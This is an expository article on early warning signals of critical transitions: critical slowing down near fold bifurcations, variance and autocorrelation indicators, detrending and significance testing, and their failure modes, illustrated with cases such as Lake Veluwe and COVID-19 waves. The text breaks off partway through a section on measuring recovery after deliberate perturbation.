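# Early Warning Signals of Critical Transitions in Complex Adaptive Systems

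## What is a critical transition, and why might a system slow down before one?

A critical transition is an abrupt and lasting change in a system. It happens when a slowly changing condition passes a threshold at which the system's current state stops being stable. Researchers have looked for such transitions in lakes, fisheries, the climate, the brain and financial markets. Early warning signals are statistics that should shift before the system reaches the threshold, because many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances near it. They are appealing largely because researchers may be able to compute them from a record of the system's ordinary fluctuations, without a detailed model of the system.

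### A lake that lost its clear water

Shallow lakes are the textbook example of a critical transition, and Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is one of the better-measured cases. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reconstructs its history from more than thirty years of monitoring. The lake formed in 1957 as a by-product of land reclamation. It covers about 30 square kilometres and averages only 1.5 metres deep. At first the bottom was visible everywhere, even in summer, and stoneworts (algae that grow like rooted plants) covered about 60 per cent of it. Then phosphorus from sewage works and farm streams built up. By 1969 the average summer phosphorus concentration had passed 0.20 milligrams per litre and the stoneworts were thinning. Soon afterwards they were gone, cyanobacteria bloomed all year round, and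 a white disc lowered into the water disappeared within 20 centimetres of the surface.

In 1979 water managers cut the phosphorus entering the lake by about two thirds. Phosphorus and algae in the water fell promptly, to roughly a quarter of their peak levels, but the water stayed murky. Stoneworts returned only around 1990, when phosphorus had dropped below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which they had disappeared. The lake as a whole did not clear until 1996.

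A lake like this is a complex adaptive system. Its many parts interact and change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. Stoneworts spread into deeper water when light reaches it, mussels settle where there is little silt, and perch and roach take over from bream once the water clears. Yet the lake stayed either clear or turbid for years at a time. (Ibelings and colleagues also count an intermediate condition, with clear water above the plant beds and turbid water elsewhere.) Each condition was a stable state, meaning that the lake returned to it after a small disturbance. For example, when dredging and record rainfall clouded the restored lake in 2002, the water was clear again from 2003.

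Positive feedback, in which a change promotes more of itself, largely holds a lake in such a state. Stoneworts hold down sediment, compete with algae for nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae. All of this clears the water, and clearer water lets more stoneworts grow. The turbid state has its own feedbacks. Cyanobacteria shade the water and tolerate shade better than their competitors, while wind and foraging bream keep stirring up mud from a bottom without plants. In Lake Veluwe the mud mattered most. After 1979, suspended matter replaced algae as the main thing blocking light, so cutting phosphorus did little to clear the water until commercial fishing had reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

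Phosphorus is the control parameter here, the slowly changing condition that moves the system towards or away from a threshold value called the tipping point. Lake Veluwe seems to have had two tipping points, one near 0.20 milligrams per litre as phosphorus rose and one near 0.10 as it fell. Between those values, the lake could be clear or turbid, depending on its earlier state. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it means that undoing the damage takes a larger change in conditions than the one that caused it.

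### Which abrupt changes count

A regime shift is any abrupt and lasting change in how a system behaves, whatever its cause. A critical transition is a regime shift that occurs because the current stable state disappears or loses stability at a threshold. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dakos (2011) illustrates the difference with a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball's position is the state of the system, and the bottom of each valley is a stable state. The valley around it is that state's basin of attraction, the set of positions from which the ball rolls back to the bottom. Changing the control parameter reshapes the landscape. In a critical transition, the valley under the ball gets shallower until it disappears, and the ball rolls elsewhere.

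Regime shifts can also have other causes. A chemical spill could cause abrupt, lasting damage to a lake even if the lake's own dynamics had no threshold. Some systems also respond steeply to a small change in conditions, then return just as readily when the change is reversed. An abrupt shift is therefore weak evidence of a critical transition. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes*, a 2024 study of Lake Sanabria in Spain, sets out five conditions for calling a regime shift a critical transition: the shift is abrupt, positive feedback drives it, it follows a small step in the control parameter, the system's states cluster around two values, and the system returns by a different path (hysteresis). Lake Sanabria met some of these conditions, but the record was too short to test properly for hysteresis.

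Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, cite a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh waters, very few of which met strict criteria. They also tested the textbook case, using simulations and records from 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They found that average algal levels over several years followed nutrient levels, and that two alternative states weren't needed to explain the pattern.

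That result is more consistent with Lake Veluwe than it seems, because the algae there also fell promptly with the phosphorus, and the long delay was in the plants and the mud. But Ibelings and colleagues say that field data alone cannot prove that alternative stable states exist, and some of their early figures are reconstructions (they inferred plant cover in the 1960s from counts of plant-eating birds). The mathematics below holds for any system that has a tipping point, but determining whether a given system has one is a separate and often harder problem.

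Recent reviews sort abrupt transitions by mechanism. In a bifurcation-induced transition, the control parameter drifts slowly to a bifurcation, a value at which the number or stability of the system's long-run states changes. In a noise-induced transition, a random shock pushes the ball over the hill before the parameter reaches the bifurcation, while the ball's valley still exists. A rate-induced transition happens when conditions change faster than the system can follow. The valley keeps its shape but moves sideways so quickly that the ball ends up on the other side of the hill.

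Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, call all of these "tipping" and add several more kinds, including a single large shock and a delayed collapse after a long, deceptively calm transient. Here, only the bifurcation-induced kind counts as a critical transition. Real cases will usually be mixtures, since, as Hastings and colleagues put it, "Nature does not follow theorems nor obey asymptotic limits". The distinction still matters a great deal for warnings because the standard signals depend on a gradual loss of stability. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, expect these signals mainly before bifurcations, possibly before rate-induced transitions, and much less before noise-induced ones.

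### Why recovery slows near a fold

Most of the theory concerns the fold bifurcation, the point at which a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and vanish, leaving the system to jump elsewhere. The simplest equation that has one is

dx/dt = m − x²

where x is the state of the system and m is the control parameter. An equilibrium is a value of x at which nothing changes, so that x² = m. For positive m there are two, at x = √m and x = −√m. At m = 0 they merge, and for negative m there are none, so x falls without limit. The tipping point is m = 0, and m itself measures the distance to it.

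To see what happens after a small disturbance, put the system slightly off its upper equilibrium, at x = √m + y. Substituting this into the equation gives

dy/dt = −2√m · y − y²

When y is small, y² is much smaller, so we can drop it. The remaining equation has the solution y(t) = y(0) · exp(−2√m · t), so the disturbance decays exponentially and the equilibrium is stable. The same steps at x = −√m give a disturbance that grows at the rate 2√m, so that equilibrium is unstable and corresponds to the hilltop.

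The recovery rate, the speed at which a small disturbance dies away, is therefore r = 2√m. Its inverse, the recovery time, is how long a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its initial size. The recovery rate is 2 at m = 1 and 1 at m = 0.25, so cutting the distance to the threshold to a quarter halves the rate. It falls to 0.2 at m = 0.01 and to zero at the tipping point, a decline called critical slowing down.

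Other equations with a fold show the same effect. The recovery rate is how steeply the curve of dx/dt against x crosses zero at the stable state. At a fold the curve only touches zero, so its slope there, and therefore the recovery rate, is zero. *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) explains that, by the centre manifold theorem, even a system with many variables behaves like one of a handful of very simple equations when it is close to such a threshold. This is the reason to hope that a lake and an ocean current might give the same kind of warning.

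The equation leaves out the place where the system lands. For that one needs a second stable state, and Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, use a cubic that supplies it:

dx/dt = x − x³ + φ

The upper stable state exists only while φ is above −0.385, and the lower one only while φ is below 0.385. Between those values both exist, separated by an unstable state. If the system starts in the upper state and φ slowly declines, it stays there until φ reaches −0.385, then drops to the lower state. It jumps back up only when φ has risen to 0.385. This is the hysteresis seen in Lake Veluwe. Near each of the two folds, the behaviour reduces to the simpler equation in m.

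Systems also slow down near thresholds that don't lead to abrupt change. In a transcritical bifurcation, for example, two equilibria meet and exchange stability, and the recovery rate falls to zero, but a harvested population may decline smoothly to extinction instead of collapsing. So a falling recovery rate is evidence that some threshold is near, but it is little help in predicting how bad crossing it would be.

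### From slow recovery to variance and autocorrelation

The direct way to detect this slowing would be to push the system a little and time its return, but that is mostly impractical for a lake or a climate. However, weather, chance births and deaths, or stray orders in a market constantly push nearly all real systems, and the systems' responses carry the same information.

Suppose, then, that white noise of strength s acts on the system. White noise means random pushes that are independent from one moment to the next. Close to the stable state, the deviation y follows

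dy/dt = −r·y + s·ξ(t)

where ξ(t) is the noise. The variance of y, its average squared distance from equilibrium, changes for two reasons: noise adds to it at the rate s², and recovery removes it at the rate 2r times its current value. The two balance when

variance = s²/(2r)

The autocorrelation is the correlation between the deviation now and the deviation after a delay D. Over that delay recovery shrinks the present deviation by the factor exp(−rD), and the noise arriving in the meantime has nothing to do with it, so

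autocorrelation at delay D = exp(−rD)

For measurements taken at regular intervals of length D, this is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. Intuitively, when recovery is weak, the system is still responding to one shock when the next arrives. The effects accumulate, which raises the variance, and each state resembles the one just before it, which raises the autocorrelation. Statistics like these are called generic indicators because they are supposed to provide warning without a model of the particular system.

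Take a system whose recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1, measured once per unit of time (D = 1). Its recovery time grows from 1 to 10. Its autocorrelation goes from exp(−1) = 0.37 to exp(−0.1) = 0.90, and its variance from 0.5s² to 5s², a tenfold increase. If the threshold is a fold, each recovery rate corresponds to a distance m:

| Distance to threshold, m | Recovery rate, r | Recovery time | Autocorrelation (D = 1) | Variance, relative to the first row |
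|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 0.0625 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.0025 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 |

The first two columns show that the distance must shrink a hundredfold for the variance to rise tenfold. When the system has covered half the distance to the fold, the variance is up by only about 40 per cent, which ordinary sampling error can easily hide. Because of the square root, most of the increase comes at the very end. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) notes that slowing down starts far from the bifurcation in various models. This is also true of the fold, but the effect can stay small for a long time.

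Scheffer and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated population under harvesting. Near its tipping point the standard deviation was 0.091, compared with 0.016 far from it, and the correlation between successive states had risen from 0.76 to 0.90. They also derive the two indicators slightly differently, with one random shock of standard deviation σ per time step. If each deviation is a times the previous one plus the shock, then a is the lag-1 autocorrelation, equal to exp(−r) for a step of length 1, and the variance is σ²/(1 − a²). As r goes to zero, a goes to 1 and the variance grows without limit, as before. In the worked example, however, the variance rises about 4.8 times instead of ten, because shocks that come once per step have less opportunity to accumulate than shocks that arrive continuously. The predicted direction of change is therefore more robust than its size, which depends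 on how the noise enters the system.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The formulas assume that the control parameter changes slowly, the noise is small and constant, and the system stays near its equilibrium. When these assumptions fail, the indicators can be misleading.

Slow forcing means that m barely moves during one recovery time, so that the system has effectively settled at each value of m before the next one arrives. This assumption undermines itself to some extent, since the recovery time grows without bound at the fold and any steady drift eventually becomes too fast. It fails altogether in rate-induced transitions, and a small change to the fold equation shows how. Let the whole landscape slide upwards at speed v:

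dx/dt = m − (x − vt)²

A stable state exists at every instant, at vt + √m, and m never changes, so no bifurcation occurs in the usual sense. The system's position relative to the moving landscape is z = x − vt, which gives dz/dt = (m − v) − z². This is the fold equation again, with m − v in place of m. The system trails behind the moving state but keeps up with it if v is smaller than m, and falls behind permanently if v is larger.

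Fang and colleagues find the same kind of cut-off in simulations with a simple model of the Earth's energy balance. The critical rate is about 0.175, and they show the two outcomes with runs at 0.16 and 0.18. In the sliding fold, the recovery rate relative to the moving state is 2√(m − v), so recovery slows as the speed v rises. A gradual increase in speed would therefore produce slowing down, while a sudden jump would not. This may be why Dakos and colleagues allow for warnings before some rate-induced transitions, while Fang and colleagues consider equilibrium-based methods invalid for such transitions.

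The assumption of constant noise matters because the variance formula contains s, so stronger shocks raise the variance even if the recovery rate has not changed. The autocorrelation formula does not contain s, which is one reason researchers usually report both. The noise is also assumed to be white, because if successive shocks resemble each other, some of the measured autocorrelation comes from the shocks and not from the system.

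Staying near equilibrium is the most restrictive requirement, because the linear equation for y has no hilltop. In the fold, the stable and unstable states are 2√m apart, and the hilltop is (4/3)·m^(3/2) above the stable state in the units of the landscape picture. Cutting m to a quarter halves the gap and reduces the height to an eighth. For weak noise, the average wait before a random escape grows exponentially with the height. Hastings and colleagues give the logarithm of this wait as roughly twice the height divided by the square of the noise strength. With s = 0.4, the exponential factor is about 17 million at m = 1 and about 8 at m = 0.25.

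So a noisy system will typically jump well before it reaches the bifurcation. The worked example above therefore describes a system with very little noise. At r = 0.1 the gap is only 0.1 wide, and s would have to be around 0.01 or smaller for the system to still be in its valley. Most real transitions of this type presumably result from both lost stability and a badly timed shock. Warnings can still be useful as evidence that a jump is becoming more likely, but they cannot predict exactly when it will happen.

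### From Wissel to Scheffer

The mathematics of slowing down near a bifurcation is older than its use as a warning. Kefi (2013) traces the search for indicators back to Gilmore, who wrote of "catastrophe flags" in 1981. In the same year, a German conference paper by the ecologist Christian Wissel, *Lassen sich ökologische Instabilitäten Vorhersagen* ("Can ecological instabilities be predicted"), showed that the characteristic return time increases as a threshold approaches. Wissel (1981) proposed extrapolating that trend to estimate where the threshold lies. This was more ambitious than most later work, which usually concludes only that a system has become less stable. *A universal law of the characteristic return time near thresholds* (Wissel, 1984) then put the claim about return time in general form.

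Little came of it for almost two decades, perhaps partly because the fold had a poor reputation after controversy in the 1970s over loose applications of catastrophe theory. Researchers also still needed a practical way to estimate the return time from natural fluctuations instead of deliberate disturbances. Ives worked on this for ecological populations in 1995. In 2004 Held and Kleinen found rising autocorrelation in a model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation as it neared a bifurcation, and in 2006 Carpenter and Brock found rising variance in a model of a lake.

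Scheffer and colleagues brought these ideas together in a 2009 *Nature* review that treated ecosystems, climate, seizures and markets within one framework. Interest grew quickly. Dakos and colleagues searched the literature for work on warnings of abrupt shifts and found 11 publications from 1960 to 2004, and 887 from 2004 to early 2023.

The 2009 review had limited evidence for its broad scope. Controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells had confirmed that slowing down occurs at bifurcations, but most research on warnings still used simple models. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that the method could fail on real data, and they distinguished two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning with no subsequent transition. It can arise by chance or because an unrelated trend in the system or its surroundings raises the indicators. A missed detection is a transition without a warning,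 which can happen when the record is too short to show the signal or when a rare extreme event causes the transition without a gradual approach.

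## How is a warning computed from data, and what can make it mislead?

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation start from a known recovery rate, but in practice the rate is unknown and only measurements are available. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out a procedure for computing a warning from measurements, and much later work follows it. They tested it on simulated records because nobody can be sure that the transition in most real records was critical.

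Their main example is a harvested population that follows

dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − c·x²/(x² + 1)

plus random shocks. Here x is the population's biomass, the first term is its growth and the second is the harvest. The control parameter is c, the maximum harvest rate, and there is a fold at c ≈ 2.604. Dakos and colleagues raised c steadily from 1 to 2.68 over 1,000 time steps and added some measurement error. The population collapsed at about step 970. They then analysed the first 970 steps as though the record were all they had.

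### Preparing the record

The analyst has to choose a variable, and a natural choice can be useless. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which studies waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency futures, uses the logarithm of the price instead of the return (the change in price from one moment to the next). In an efficient market, the lag-1 autocorrelation of returns is close to zero by construction, so a rise in it is the wrong signal to look for. Convenient proxies can also fail, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found for the collapse of honey bee colonies.

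Measurements should be evenly spaced and closer together than the recovery time. If the interval is ten recovery times, the autocorrelation is only 0.00005. If the recovery rate then halves, the autocorrelation rises to 0.007, a difference that would be undetectable in any realistic record. Many monitoring programmes have this problem because they space their samples specifically to avoid autocorrelation, as Dakos and colleagues point out. Filling gaps by interpolation artificially raises the autocorrelation, because interpolated values resemble their neighbours.

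A trend in the data can also produce a false warning. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) added noise to twelve smooth curves of growth and decay, none of which has a tipping point. The noise was either constant in size or proportional to the curve's height. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the standard deviation and the autocorrelation both rose clearly.

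Quadratic growth shows how this happens. The curve climbs from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and each window covers 500 steps. In the first window the curve is almost flat, so the standard deviation is about 0.01 and the autocorrelation is about zero. In the last window the curve climbs by nearly 0.1. That climb alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.028, which brings the total to 0.030. Neighbouring points on a slope are also alike, so the autocorrelation is about 0.89. Nothing about the system's stability has changed. (A straight line with constant noise gives no false signal, because it adds the same amount to every window.)

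Jäger and Füllsack removed all 11 false signals by subtracting the trend, whichever detrending method they used, while rescaling the data removed none. They also found that both indicators rise in the raw record of global surface temperature but not after detrending.

Detrending can also subtract too much. Dakos and colleagues used Gaussian smoothing, a moving average that gives nearby points more weight, with a bandwidth of 10 per cent of the record. When they made the bandwidth very small, the smoothed curve followed the fluctuations, and the standard deviation of the remainder sometimes fell as the collapse approached. Jäger and Füllsack raise the question of how often detrending destroys a true signal in practice but do not test it, and it remains open.

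Seasons need similar treatment, since a yearly cycle makes neighbouring measurements alike for reasons unrelated to recovery. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, studied a harder case, in which a seasonal force drives the system back and forth between two states every cycle until the force becomes too weak to do so. They cut the record at each jump, removed the trend within each piece, and computed one variance and one autocorrelation per cycle. The jumps moved towards the peak of the seasonal force as the threshold approached, and this change in timing gave a stronger warning than either the variance or the autocorrelation.

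### Sliding a window and measuring the trend

After detrending, the analyst computes the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation within a window, moves the window forward and repeats. Dakos and colleagues used a window of 485 steps, half the record. A longer window gives more precise estimates, but it blurs changes and leaves fewer independent estimates. There may be no good compromise when the record is short. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, the experimenters sampled every three days, so a 30-day window contained only ten observations. The indicators often appeared to fall over time with that window, but not with a 15-day window.

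The usual summary of the trend is Kendall's τ. Take every pair of indicator values, score it +1 if the later value is higher and −1 if it is lower, and average the scores:

τ = [2/(n(n − 1))] · Σ sign(xⱼ − xᵢ), summed over all pairs in which i comes before j

For the values 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.70, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Because τ measures only how consistent a trend is, an unbroken rise gives τ = 1 however small it is. In the simulated collapse, the autocorrelation of the detrended data had a τ of 0.944.

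A τ that high is weaker evidence than it looks, because overlapping windows can easily produce high values. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, simulated the same kind of harvested population 400 times with the harvest rate fixed, so that no transition was approaching. Each record had 12,000 points, and they moved the window 100 points at a time, so a window of half the record yields 61 indicator values. If those values were independent, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and anything above 0.2 would be rare. But only the first and last windows have no data in common. Neighbouring values are nearly identical, so a chance difference between the two halves of the record looks like a steady trend. In their simulations, a τ at the 90th percentile for windows of 5 per cent of the record was only at the 60th percentile for windows of half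 the record.

Sparse data can also hide a real trend. When Chen and colleagues simulated populations approaching the fold, τ was mostly positive with 2,000 or more observations, but with 200 its distribution was almost symmetric around zero.

### Testing against surrogate series

To interpret a τ, one needs to know what values chance would produce in a record of the same length and memory, analysed with the same window size. Dakos and colleagues fitted the detrended data with an ARMA model, a linear model with constant coefficients in which each value depends on a few previous values and shocks. They used the model to generate 1,000 artificial records, called surrogate series, and computed τ for each in the same way. The surrogate series fluctuate much like the original, but their stability does not change.

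The rise in autocorrelation easily passed this test (P ≤ 0.001). The rise in standard deviation, the other main indicator, was not significant at the conventional 5 per cent level (P = 0.073), even with 970 evenly spaced points from a system that was certain to collapse. The trend in skewness was far from significant.

A P value of 0.001 means that a stable linear process would produce a trend as strong as the one observed about once in 1,000 records. As Chen and colleagues point out, it does not mean that a transition is 99.9 per cent likely. (They then describe it as the probability that such a process generated the data, which is also wrong.) Rejecting the stable linear process doesn't rule out any other explanation of the trend. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) stresses that a significant trend can have causes unrelated to slowing down, and that choosing a surrogate is difficult.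 Surrogates can be made by scrambling the timing of the record's component waves while keeping their strengths, reshuffling the record in blocks, or simulating a fitted model, and the results may differ. Chen and colleagues recommend a modified Mann–Kendall test, which needs no surrogates because it estimates the spread of τ from the autocorrelation of the indicator series itself.

The number of choices so far is itself a problem, because a researcher could report only a setting that worked. Dakos and colleagues repeated their analysis with windows from 25 to 75 per cent of the record and bandwidths from 5 to 200 steps, and the trend in autocorrelation was significant for every combination. *Where does the criticality live?* similarly tests 39 settings per variable and reports the share that give a significant rise. That seems much better than reporting a single setting. *Early warning skill,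 extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that variables, filters and thresholds tuned to past transitions may give false alarms for future transitions or miss them.

Researchers studying a past transition also know where to end their data. Dakos and colleagues cut their record at step 970 because they could see the collapse. Someone monitoring a live system has to test again as each new measurement arrives, and every test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) handles this by running the whole sequence of tests on each surrogate series and recording the highest score. Setting the alarm threshold from those maxima controls the chance of a false alarm over the entire monitoring period, if the surrogates are realistic.

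### Skewness, spectra and flickering

The main generic indicators are variance and autocorrelation. Others include skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution of fluctuations is. Near a fold, the valley is gentler on the side facing the hilltop, so fluctuations reach further in that direction and their distribution becomes more lopsided. Skewness may rise or fall, depending on which side the other state is on.

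Spectral measures split the fluctuations into slow and fast components. For the linear equation in the previous section, the power at frequency ω is proportional to s²/(r² + ω²). When the recovery rate r falls from 1 to 0.1, power at the lowest frequencies grows a hundredfold and variance grows tenfold, while power at high frequencies barely changes. This shift towards slow fluctuations is called spectral reddening. The larger response is attractive, but Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, note that using it requires more frequent sampling than is often available.

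Flickering happens when noise is strong enough to push a system back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one. *Flickering as an early warning signal* (Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer, 2013) treats it as a warning for noisy systems. The usual indicators may not rise steadily during flickering. In a second simulation by Dakos and colleagues, with 10,000 steps and stronger noise, the autocorrelation was close to 1 and increased only weakly. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then fell, so a test that required an uninterrupted rise would have missed the warning. It fell because the population was by then spending nearly all its time in the collapsed state.

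### Transitions that arrive without a warning

The formulas depend on assumptions that can each fail. They assume slow forcing, small and constant noise, and a system that stays near its equilibrium. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) points out that they also assume the slowing appears in the measured variable.

A transition caused purely by noise produces no advance signal for the indicators to detect. With moderate noise, the warning comes too late. Proverbio and colleagues simulated a gene that activates its own production and recorded when each indicator first became significant. Above a certain noise strength, many of the simulated cells had already switched by that point, so the indicators were detecting transitions in progress.

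A change in the noise can also cancel the signal. In the fold equation, the stable state is at √m. If the shocks are proportional to x, the variance becomes m·s²/(4√m) = s²√m/4, which falls to zero at the tipping point instead of growing without limit. This case is extreme because the simplest fold equation places the tipping point at x = 0. In the harvested population, the shocks were also proportional to biomass, but the expected trends still appeared. Autocorrelation avoids this problem because it does not depend on the size of the shocks.

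Some systems recover from disturbances faster as they approach a transition. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, describe models in which changing conditions narrow the valley instead of flattening it, so the ball returns faster, and variance and autocorrelation fall. They call the standard signatures "necessary but not sufficient" for an approaching transition, but their own example seems to count against the signatures being necessary.

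Fast forcing can weaken or strengthen the trends in warning signals, depending on how much of the record is analysed. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, simulated populations under ten rates of increasing harvest and under no harvest. When they used the full record up to the collapse, slow forcing generally gave stronger trends, because the population lasted longer and left more data. When they used only the last 240 points of every record, fast forcing gave stronger trends, because the system moved further towards the threshold within those points. The equal-length comparison is the relevant one for a population that has been monitored for a fixed number of years and has not yet collapsed.

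The approach fails, however, if the forcing is as fast as the system's response. Europe's second wave of COVID-19 in 2020 is an example. An epidemic has a threshold at R = 1, where R is the average number of people each infected person infects. Theory predicts slowing down as R climbs towards 1 from below. Yet ten indicators failed to rise reliably before the second wave in any European country examined, and five of the indicators tended to fall.

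This appears to have happened because the first wave had not finished. Lockdowns had pushed R below 1, but cases were still declining when R started to climb again. Across countries, R took a median of 42 days to rise from its minimum to its subsequent maximum. The indicators therefore measured the decline of the first wave rather than small fluctuations around an equilibrium. Simulations support this explanation. When R stayed at 0.5 for 200 days before rising, most indicators worked well. When it stayed there for only 25 days and then rose quickly, autocorrelation tended to fall as R approached the threshold, and a standard surrogate test almost never detected the approaching wave.

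### When stable variables hide an unstable one

All the formulas so far describe a system with one variable. Real systems have many, and usually only some combination of them is losing stability. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show with a simple model how much this matters. Let x follow the fold equation with noise, let y be an unrelated variable that always recovers at the same rate β, and suppose that the instrument records a mixture of the two:

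z = x·cos θ + y·sin θ

The angle θ describes how far the measurement points away from the direction that is becoming unstable. Because x and y are independent, their variances simply add:

variance of z = cos²θ · s²/(4√m) + sin²θ · u²/(2β)

where s and u are the strengths of the noise acting on x and y. Only the first term depends on the distance to the threshold, m. It grows without limit as m goes to zero, so the warning does eventually appear unless the measurement misses x completely. But until then the constant second term can swamp it.

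For a worked example, suppose that at m = 0.25 the stable variable contributes nine times as much variance to z as the weakening one. Let β = 1, so that x and y start with the same recovery rate. The autocorrelation of z is the average of the two autocorrelations, weighted by their shares of the variance. With measurements one time unit apart, the linear formulas give:

| Distance to threshold, m | Variance of x, relative to the first row | Variance of z, relative to the first row | Autocorrelation of x | Autocorrelation of z |
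|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.0625 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.0025 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Suppose an analyst can detect a rise in variance only once it reaches 50 per cent. They would notice it at m = 0.11 if they measured x, with 44 per cent of the original distance left, but not until m = 0.007 if they measured z, with less than 3 per cent left.

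The mixture also distorts estimates of how much time remains. For x alone, the distance to the threshold is proportional to one over the variance squared. An analyst who applied this rule to z at m = 0.01 would conclude that 51 per cent of the original distance was left, when the true figure is 4 per cent. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen prove that in their model the error always makes the system look further from tipping than it is. This seems to me the most worrying of the failures, because the mistake can't be detected from the record.

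Inertia can also make a warning depend on which variable is measured. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider a system with momentum and friction, like a weight on a spring in a thick liquid. As the threshold approaches, the variance of its position grows without limit, but the variance of its velocity stays constant and its velocity shows no critical slowing down. A record of changes can therefore contain no warning when a record of levels would. The autocorrelation of the position also rises to 1, but with heavy friction it starts close to 1 and has little room to rise.

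Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also replace white noise with coloured noise, in which successive shocks resemble each other. If the correlation between shocks decays at rate β, the variance is proportional to 1/[r(r + β)], where r is the recovery rate. With β = 0.1, the variance grows 55-fold as r falls from 1 to 0.1, compared with tenfold under white noise. But the autocorrelation at a delay of 1 only rises from 0.96 to 0.995. Such slow fluctuations also require a much longer window for a reliable estimate of the variance, so they conclude that the smaller increase under white noise may be easier to detect.

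### Warnings without a tipping point

Changes in the noise can imitate a loss of stability. Checking the autocorrelation guards against a change in the strength of white noise, but not against a change in the noise's memory. Suppose the recovery rate stays at 1 and the strength of the coloured noise is constant, but the noise's memory lengthens as β falls from 1 to 0.1. The autocorrelation then rises from 0.74 to 0.96 and the variance by about 80 per cent. Both increases would normally suggest an approaching threshold, but the system's stability has not changed. A surrogate test cannot rule out this false warning, because the trend is real. Doing so would require separate information about the shocks, such as weather records for a lake.

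In other cases the system really is slowing down, but no abrupt change follows. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, varied the carrying capacity in the harvesting equation given above. At 10, the value used there, the population collapses through a fold. At 5.2 it drops steeply but continuously, and at 2 it declines smoothly and reversibly with no bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the last.

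This is not a statistical accident. If f is the growth rate of the population at biomass x and harvest rate c, then f = 0 at equilibrium, and a small change in c moves the equilibrium by

dx/dc = (∂f/∂c)/r

Because the recovery rate is in the denominator, for a given direct effect of harvesting on growth, a population that recovers slowly from shocks also has an equilibrium that moves a lot when conditions change slightly. In the smooth case, the recovery rate dips where the response curve is steepest, then rises again without reaching zero.

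This is a false alarm by the definition used here, because no transition follows. But a manager may well want to know that a fishery has become unusually sensitive to further harvesting, even if the decline would be gradual, and Kéfi and colleagues suggest using the indicators more broadly to detect such sensitivity. The indicators cannot distinguish a gradual decline from a collapse that would be hard to reverse. That requires other evidence, such as the conditions that researchers checked at Lake Sanabria.

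## What happens when researchers push a system and time its recovery?

Variance and autocorrelation are indirect evidence about the recovery rate, because they also depend on the shocks that strike the system. A researcher who disturbs the system deliberately knows when the disturbance came and how large it was, and so is much less likely to mistake a change in the strength or autocorrelation of the background noise for a loss of stability. Dakos and colleagues caution that the method requires a well-defined disturbance and clear knowledge of when the system is back at equilibrium, and that researchers often have neither outside the laboratory.

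### From a recovery curve to a rate

Taking logarithms turns the exponential decay of a small deviation y into a straight line:

ln y(t) = ln y(0) − r·t

The researcher plots the logarithm of the deviation against time, and the slope of the line is −r. Suppose a culture normally contains 100 units of biomass, and someone removes 10 units once when the culture is far from a threshold and once when it is near it.

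| Day | Biomass, far from threshold | Deviation | Biomass, near threshold | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 93.9 | 6.1 | 91.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 96.3 | 3.7 | 91.8 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 97.8 | 2.2 | 92.6 | 7.4 |

Fitting a line to the logarithms gives r = 0.50 per day in the first case and 0.10 in the second, so the recovery time grew from 2 days to 10. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed equilibrium. If the researcher thought the culture normally held 99 units, a 1 per cent mistake, the first rate would come out as 0.67, about a third too high.

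The gain from pushing can be large. If a system follows the linear equation for y, its equilibrium is known and someone measures it very frequently, the relative error in the estimated rate is approximately

√(2/(rT)) from passive observation for a time T

2σ/P from one complete recovery after a push of size P

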